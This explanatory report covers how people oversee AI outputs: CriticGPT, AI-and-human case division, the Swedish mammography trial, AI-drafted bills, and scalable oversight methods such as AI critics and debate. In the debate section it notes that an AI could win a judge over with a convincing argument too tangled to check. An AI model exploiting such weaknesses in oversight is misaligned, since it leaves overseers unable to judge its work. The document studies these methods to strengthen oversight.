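CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than programmers from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the programmers wrote shorter reviews, and then because they lacked knowledge of particular software. They add that some people could surely have beaten the AI.

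### What people achieved with CriticGPT

OpenAI had some programmers start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their critiques covered the serious problems more fully than those of programmers working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. On code with planted bugs, though, their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review also added little to it.

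OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes people with CriticGPT as outperforming people without it 60% of the time. This is how often other programmers, comparing pairs of critiques, preferred the one written with CriticGPT's help, where 50% would be a tie. Their preference doesn't establish that anyone made a more accurate decision. Critiques written by CriticGPT alone did about as well, beating those of unaided people 63% of the time.

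McAleese and colleagues also tested judgment more directly. They gave programmers two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which worked, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help. The researchers suspect that this critic couldn't find the bugs, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution.

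In another test, a critic examined ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person rechecked the answer using the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating in only 6% of cases. Some of this gap comes from selection, because people used critiques to recheck only the answers where the critic had reported a problem. That selection may itself be useful to a developer with limited time.

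The paper doesn't report how long people took with the critic's help, but starting from an AI's comments saved no time in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

### Real and invented flaws

A critic that flags more problems will usually catch more real bugs, but it will also raise more trivial objections and report more problems that don't exist. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT also flagged that the program opened files only for reading, though the user hadn't said this was a problem.

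OpenAI controlled this trade-off by having the critic generate 28 versions of each critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

Raising the length bonus favours longer critiques. Depending on the setting, CriticGPT criticised an average of two to five passages per critique. Longer critiques have better recall (they identify a larger share of the real problems) but worse precision (a smaller share of the problems they identify are real). People who edited the critiques achieved a better combination of recall and precision than CriticGPT could at any setting.

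How long an AI's critique should be depends on how much time its false complaints waste. Suppose one in five of the additional complaints in a longer critique is real, and each complaint takes three minutes to check. Each extra bug then takes 15 minutes to find, which is worth the time for a security hole but not for a badly named variable. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding false complaints would produce the best ratings for training ChatGPT. They also warn that an AI critic might introduce consistent biases of its own into those ratings.

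Current models would surely catch more of these bugs than CriticGPT did, but the developers in the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues still complained that AI comments missed important issues. The quality of the critic also only partly determines whether the people reading its comments make better decisions.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can change when people see the AI's suggestion rather than what it shows. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. One group made a decision first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

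The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Two comparison groups saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

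| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But they didn't significantly improve accuracy across all the meals, apparently because people also made less use of the good suggestions. Based on the table, accuracy on meals the AI got right appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Such a design is worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

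The figures combine all three designs, so they are only weak evidence for deciding first in particular. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs, but they didn't have enough participants to rule one out. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the versions they liked and trusted most. A company that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could therefore end up with the one that helps them least in catching the AI's mistakes.

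In the 2026 heart-sound experiment, deciding first did not improve overall accuracy, and participants who decided first did worse on the last ten recordings. Each group had only 24 people, so this is not strong evidence that deciding first does harm, but it does count against relying on the practice as a safeguard.

The difficulty of checking the AI's answers may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The meal assistant listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording but had no new evidence about who was right. The doctor had also read that the AI was 96% accurate. Deciding first gives people an opinion to compare with the AI's, but they still need a way to settle any disagreement.

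The extra time depends on the design and on how hurried people are. The 30-second wait applies to every case. In the experiment on prescribing for aliens, deciding first took three seconds longer per patient without a timer and 14 seconds longer with one. Schlicker and colleagues also expect deciding first to lengthen diagnosis, but suggest it may help doctors keep their skills.

Deciding before consulting the AI may also be worth the time because it leaves a record of what people would have decided alone. An auditor who knows the right answers can compare the first and final decisions to see whether the AI is helping, as the researchers did in the heart-sound experiment.

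### Recommendations or tools for testing a hypothesis

An AI system can also help people examine the evidence without recommending an answer. Benk and Miller illustrate this with two investigators searching for a suspect in thousands of files. One receives a suggested match with supporting passages highlighted. The other receives no suggestion but can use the system to explore ambiguities and other interpretations. Both may name the same suspect, but one may require much more evidence than the other before doing so.

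In an experiment with word puzzles in March 2026, Benk and Miller compared five groups. One had no AI and another had tools for exploring hypotheses. The other three received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. These three groups all needed less evidence than the group without AI before saying that a theme was present, and the difference was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.

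Adding exploration tools to a recommendation didn't remove the shift. Similarly, in the DeepMind experiment, people with good quotes still followed wrong verdicts. In both experiments, an answer already on the screen still influenced people who had the means to check it.

Participants who knew more about the subject were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required before deciding that it was. With practice, the two groups that received recommendations, either alone or with explanations, required less evidence in the second half of the experiment than in the first. People with only the exploration tools kept roughly the same standard.

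Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and warn that it could lead an investigator to accuse innocent people. That concern is reasonable where false accusations are the main danger. But in the puzzles, people without AI were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If themes were present about half the time, and missing a theme was as bad as reporting one that wasn't there, needing somewhat less evidence would have been an improvement.

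People with only the exploration tools took 68% longer per puzzle than people who received only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. DeepMind's fact-checkers also took longer when they had evidence without a verdict, but at first they became more accurate. A plausible reason for the difference is that the quotes gave the fact-checkers facts they might not have found, whereas the word puzzles already had all the words on the screen.

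## Which cases should go to people

All the designs compared so far have a person review every case. The alternative is to let the AI decide some cases by itself and give people more time for the rest. Google DeepMind's fact-checking team did this when it asked people to vote only on the sentences where its AI's confidence was lowest. Whether this works depends on which cases people judge better than the AI does.

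### When the combination does worse than one of its parts

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with that AI on the same task. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
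|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually performed better with AI help than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The exception was tasks where people outperformed the AI, and there the combination did better than either alone.

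One of the pooled experiments shows the pattern in two tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, people with the AI must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements with it over birds, but only 60% over hotels. Always following the AI in the hotel disagreements would have been right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

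*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. A simpler explanation for that result may be that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models improve.

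The pooled experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have used anything like a current chatbot. About 85% of the results come from tasks with a fixed set of options. Results varied widely, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to any particular tool. The split by whether the person or the AI is stronger is more useful. As AI improves, more tasks will fall in the table's last row.

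The later review *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) builds on the same analysis and argues that researchers should test whether people learn to work with an AI over time. Another later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that AI helped doctors detect things in images. But in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis it covers, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

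In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than the better of the two working alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

### A rule for dividing the cases

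Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to divide yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. Suppose the AI gives a statement a calibrated probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when x is below, and it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x),

meaning the larger of the two. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly, using whatever else they know or can find out. The AI should decide the case if max(x, 1 − x) is larger than V(x), and otherwise a person should.

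A perfectly rational person would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the AI's answer. Automation can raise accuracy only because real people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a newspaper has 100 claims to check. The AI's confidence in its answer is 95% for 60 of them and 55% for the other 40. Fact-checkers who see these confidence figures spend five minutes on each claim and get 88% of the first group right and 70% of the second.

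| Who decides | Right, of the 60 | Right, of the 40 | Total right | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 57 | 22 | 79 | 0 |
| People decide everything, with the AI's figures | 52.8 | 28 | 80.8 | 500 minutes |
| The AI decides the 60, people the 40 | 57 | 28 | 85 | 200 minutes |

Dividing the claims between people and the AI is faster and more accurate than showing people all of them. Compared with using the AI alone, it takes 200 minutes of people's time and avoids six errors, so it is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 33 minutes of work. The newspaper could also spend all 500 minutes on the uncertain claims, or 12.5 minutes each, which would probably raise people's accuracy on them above 70%.

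With this method, a designer can measure V once and then predict the accuracy of any division of cases without testing each division on people. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases they handle.

### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in July 2024 with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and could search the web. When that probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. But they did worse than the AI when it was below 33% or above 69%. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the middle range to people.

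In September 2024, a new group tried out several policies. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting zero time for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | Correct | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
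| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people made the work more accurate and cut people's time by more than half. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. When people decided everything, the same information added 3.5 points. An estimate of 45% or 60% doesn't help a person much. The useful probabilities are those near 0% or 100%, and under the divided policies the AI has already decided those cases.

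More elaborate teamwork between people and the AI would have gained little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula combining each participant's judgment with the AI's probability could reach 75.3%.

They then used the same V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without running a new experiment on people. With web search, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division between the model and people would raise this to 86.7%, with 13.9% of statements going to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people decided every case and could see the model's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

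People contribute almost nothing in total with the newer model, but the time they spend to prevent each error rises less sharply. At 45 seconds per statement, and with the gains that Agarwal and colleagues predict, people would spend about 15 minutes per prevented error with GPT-4o and about 26 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That could still be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences.

These predictions have two weaknesses. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. V also describes members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. A specialist with an hour would have a different V and might outperform the AI on many more cases.

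### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial of breast screening used AI scores to divide up radiologists' attention without letting the AI decide any case. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden, between April 2021 and December 2022, to that standard or to AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

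1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and then switched on marks showing suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

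Their interim report on the first 80,033 women shows how well the score sorted the examinations.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second readers concentrated on the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers, which cut the number of readings by 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same reduction for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the results after two years of follow-up.

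| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Nobody timed the readings. At the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving comes to about 970 hours.

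An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial gives good evidence that halving the work did not lead to many more interval cancers, but not that the AI prevented any.

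The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Even with no reduction in interval cancers, the share would have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%.

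Finding those cancers early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to lymph nodes, and they found no increase in the least dangerous type of early growth. This is encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

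### What sorting contributed

Sorting alone can't explain the additional cancers, because removing the second reader doesn't help the first one find more. The marks on the images probably helped, and the scores may have too. Radiologists in ordinary screening find a cancer in about one woman in 200, compared with one in 14 among those with a score of 10. In the experiments that Caruso, Fox and colleagues pooled, people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores to take advantage of this effect, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. The trial can't separate these influences, because every reader in the AI group had the sorting, the scores and the marks.

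Mammography also shows why maximizing accuracy can be the wrong goal. Even among women flagged as extra high risk, radiologists found cancer in only 28%, so an AI that maximized accuracy would clear all of them. If missing a cancer does as much harm as 50 false alarms, a recall is justified once the probability of cancer exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. By that standard, the uncertain cases are the women with a score of 10, the group that got two readers.

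The radiologists' judgment mattered most for the 655 women the software flagged as extra high risk. Although their instructions favored recalling these women, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 would have added as many as 400 false alarms to the 772 that occurred.

A health service might also ask whether anyone needs to read the low-risk examinations. A radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would spend about 100 hours for each cancer found among those scored 1 to 7. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as the standard pair of radiologists. This makes it plausible to fully automate the easiest cases, but doing so would remove the last person who might notice a mistake.

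### When the AI is confident and wrong

Sorting by confidence works only if the scores are reliable, and a chatbot's stated confidence may not be. When Agarwal and colleagues took GPT-4o's probabilities from its internal word predictions and corrected them against known answers, the model was right on 73.3% of statements. When they asked it to state a probability in words, it was right on only 67.5%, barely better than the 66% it would have scored by calling every statement true.

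Scores that work in one setting can also fail in another. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning system, already in use in hospitals, that ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even improving the software can change which cases go to people. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one version of a mammography AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. A hospital that updates its software without checking the cut-off may not send the women it intended to a second reader.

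In the newspaper example, suppose the AI is right about only 80% of the claims it rates as 95% certain. Dividing the work then gives 76 correct answers instead of 85, and no person checks the claims the AI got wrong.

An AI will make some confident errors even when its score is good. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave its lowest score to 26 of 1,254 breast cancers. Radiologists caught three of these at screening, and the other 23 were interval cancers. If the AI had cleared every examination with a score of 1 to 7, it would have missed about 3% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening.

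Norwegian researchers could count these errors because patients eventually fell ill and doctors recorded their cancers. A newspaper or an insurer may never learn about its AI's mistakes. To look for them, it can have people decide a random sample of the cases the AI would have decided, without seeing the AI's answers. If they find no errors in about 300 cases, the AI's error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The same checks show whether the AI's stated confidence is still accurate.

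### Keeping people in practice

Random checks would also give reviewers some ordinary cases. Otherwise they see only cases that are difficult for the AI, and in the fact-checking experiment people were right on only about 64% of such statements. Seeing only difficult cases may make it hard to learn what a normal one looks like. The Swedish trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read mammograms alone, and future radiologists will need a way to get that experience.

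There is some evidence that people lose skill when an AI does part of their work. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed too. If the loss is real, V falls over time, and anyone dividing cases based on last year's measurements would overestimate what people add. A clinic would also cope less well when the software failed.

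### Reasons to keep a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

A society may want a person to make certain decisions even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, for instance because someone must answer for the result. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may involve such decisions. In their experiment, requiring people to decide every statement lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%, which is 26 more errors per 1,000 statements, and more than doubled the human time.

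If people must decide every case, the AI's probability becomes worth showing again. In the experiment, a simpler display worked just as well as the probability. Participants who saw only one of three figures, standing for "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", were right 72.5% of the time.

A rule can also let software give one answer but require a person to give the other. California bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity, but an insurer could still let an AI approve the claims it is confident about and send the rest to doctors. Mistaken approvals would cost the insurer money, but only a doctor could deny a patient treatment. In the Los Angeles debt court, approval is the dangerous answer, because an absent defendant can lose part of their wages. Software could therefore send faulty claims back to the debt buyer, but a person would have to make every judgment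 against a defendant.

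## Judging long work such as a draft law

Sending uncertain cases to people works best when each case is small and someone eventually learns the right answer. Doctors find out within a few years whether most of the women they screened had breast cancer. A draft law can run to hundreds of pages, and decades after it passes, people may still disagree about whether it was good.

### No answer key

A reviewer can't check a new law against a list of right answers, the way they can check a debt claim for a payment date. The law's effects may take years to appear, and by then the economy and other laws will have changed, which makes it hard to tell what the law caused. Some of its flaws come from how two clauses work together, even though each looks sensible alone. Experts who have read the text closely also disagree about it, partly because they want different things from the law.

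Scientific journals have a similar problem when they ask experts to judge a paper before publication. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sort ten common criteria by how much reliable evidence reviewers have when they decide. Only one, complete reporting, is relatively easy to verify from the manuscript. For five others, including technical soundness, the evidence is partial. For the remaining four, including originality and importance, Wang and colleagues think no reliable answer exists at that point. The criteria for judging a bill would divide in much the same way. A lawyer can check today whether a bill cites the right section of an existing law, but not whether it will achieve its purpose.

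Asking more experts doesn't supply the missing answer, because experts often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, since two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would reject three quarters of each other's choices. But an AI that agreed with one of the committees could still be wrong.

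### AI-written bills and regulations in the United States

Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) describes a growing strain on the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into legal text for the House. Congressional staff and outside groups now send it bills drafted with AI, many of them full of errors. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) quotes an adviser to the office who told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take. If that is right, AI has saved time for the people who send in drafts by creating more work for the lawyers. But the claim comes from one anonymous adviser, and nobody seems to have timed the work.

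Errors in AI-drafted bills are easy to overlook. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI has trouble telling whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. AI drafts also cite the wrong parts of existing laws. A draft might also define "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

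The office was already busy. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that his office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the Congress of 2023–24. It had 68 attorneys in the second year, so each handled roughly three documents every two working days. Requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the next Congress but, as The Next Web points out, by only 5.7% over its first 13 months. Any extra strain from AI therefore probably comes more from how long each draft takes to repair than from the number of drafts.

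Burke also described a new "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and don't want a legal review. He presented it as a way to save the lawyers' time for people who do want a review, and did not connect it with AI. But a member could use it to introduce an AI-written bill whose substance none of the office's lawyers had reviewed. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

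Some officials want AI to draft regulations too. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write safety rules with Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, according to notes of the meeting. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted no more than 30 days between the first idea for a rule and a complete draft reaching the White House office that reviews regulations.

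At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. Another employee got the impression that the staff's future job would be to proofread what the AI wrote. Proofreading is a poor way to catch that kind of omission. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, still unpublished at the time, according to a staff member briefed on it.

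McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a person to draft them. In November 2026, European Parliament President Roberta Metsola told members that AI can help them draft amendments but they remain personally responsible for every decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Cigna's doctors were also responsible for the denials they signed, but that did not ensure that anyone opened the files.

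### A 60-page bill

Suppose a legislator's office uses AI to draft a 60-page bill that offers grants to repair flooded homes, and a lawyer has one day to review its 120 clauses. At two minutes per clause, reading the bill takes four hours. Comparing every clause with every other would mean checking 7,140 pairs (120 × 119 / 2), which would take 119 hours at a minute each. Most of those pairs are unrelated, and an experienced lawyer knows where problems usually occur, but reading the whole bill once is still not enough to check how its parts fit together.

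One AI tool gives the lawyer a one-page summary and the verdict "ready to introduce". Another gives no verdict but searches for flaws, quoting the relevant text for each. It reports four problems:

- An existing law counts grants as income, so a family that accepts repair money could lose its housing benefit.
- The bill pays for "essential repairs" but never defines them.
- Clause 12 entitles anyone who owns a flooded home to a grant, but clause 87 allows payment only for homes that the applicant lives in. A man who rents out his late mother's house qualifies under one clause and not under the other.
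- The strongest objection to the bill is that it would pay people to rebuild on land that will flood again.

| What the tool provides | What the lawyer can verify | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Each statement, by finding it in the bill | Whether it leaves out something important |
| Verdict | Very little without reviewing the bill | Whether the bill is ready |
| Conflict with an existing law | Both provisions, side by side | Whether there are other conflicts |
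| Undefined term | That no definition appears in the bill | How a court would read the term |
| Clauses with opposite results | The landlord's case under each clause | Which result legislators want |
| Strongest objection | Whether the bill deals with it, and the facts behind it | How much weight it deserves |

The lawyer could confirm each of the first three flaws in a few minutes. For the objection about rebuilding, the lawyer can look up whether earlier schemes had that effect, but the legislators have to decide whether it matters more than helping families now.

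The summary would save the most time, but it could leave out clause 87 even if every sentence in it were accurate. Summaries also let people process far more text than anyone will read. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all, though checking a well-chosen sample might have been enough.

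Flaw-finding tools have also had some success. In Estonia, an AI tool built by a member of the public flagged problems in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the government about €2 million a month. The House lawyers have a program, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing federal law. According to The Next Web, the program returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Like the quotes in the fact-checking experiment, its comparisons give reviewers evidence without telling them what to conclude.

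A list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that the rest of the bill is sound. But if the lawyer searches before seeing the tool's list, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the lawyer finds 10 flaws and the tool finds 12 real ones, with 6 found by both. The tool has found 60% of the lawyer's flaws. If it finds 60% of all flaws, the bill has about 20, and since the two searches together found 16, about 4 remain. The true number will be higher if both mostly noticed the same obvious flaws.

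### Splitting the task, AI critics and debate

Three of the main methods of scalable oversight can be applied to the flood bill. The first is to split the task:

1. An AI divides the question "Is this bill sound?" into smaller ones, such as "Who can get a grant?"
2. It divides those again until a person could answer each one in a few minutes.
3. People check the answers to the small questions.
4. The person in charge, or a fixed rule, combines those answers into a judgment of the whole bill.

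How the AI divides the task affects what reviewers notice. If one reviewer takes the first 30 pages and another takes the rest, neither may notice that clause 12 contradicts clause 87. A reviewer asked to work out who can get a grant would need to read both clauses.

The second method uses an AI critic, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. One AI writes the bill, another looks for flaws and points to the text that shows each one, and a person decides which flaws are real. The first AI then corrects those, and the critic searches again because a correction can introduce a new contradiction.

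Debate adds a reply. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who might be a person or a weaker AI:

1. The first AI claims that the bill never gives the same applicant two different answers.
2. The second objects that clauses 12 and 87 do so for a landlord.
3. The first replies that clause 87 covers only emergency payments.
4. The second quotes clause 87, which contains no such limit.
5. The judge reads clause 87 and decides who is right.

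The judge has settled a claim about 60 pages by reading one clause. Debate is meant to make each side search for the weakest step in the other's argument, so that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. This can fail if an AI makes an argument that sounds convincing but is too tangled for the judge to evaluate. Debate also suits some claims better than others. One real contradiction disproves the claim that a bill has none, but not the claim that it would do more good than harm.

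Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. In "open consultancy" the AI chooses which answer to defend, which is close to how most people use a chatbot.

### Tests with human judges

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies to test whether simple forms of help let people answer questions better than they would by just consulting an AI model. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants knew enough to answer unaided. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

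In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed each one with a chatbot and could change their answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the chatbot's answers. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, and wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot supported the correct answer in the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it before the experiment. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

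Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, and people who had read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison that showed this gain in accuracy, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

The second study gave people much more time. In it, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better on average than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking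 it.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, but a wrong argument can contain many true statements. A lawyer who checks ten citations in an AI's case for the flood bill and finds them all correct may likewise feel surer of its conclusion, although none of them bears on the contradiction between clauses 12 and 87.

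A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI help and was right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, though two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI was better, but the two high scores show that people could answer the questions with a search engine.

The help itself may have been poor. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions would lead a non-expert to anything useful. The models date from 2023, and the chatbot in the first study was GPT-3.5. A current model would give better guidance, but people would also find it harder to improve on its answers, because it would be right more often and contradict itself less.

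### Debate with AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The judges were AI models, not people. Each had to decide whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Both kinds of problem have known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

In open consultancy, the stronger model gave its solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

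Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the programming tests, a second model arguing for its own solution did not have the same effect, so the gain did not come merely from giving the judge more to read.

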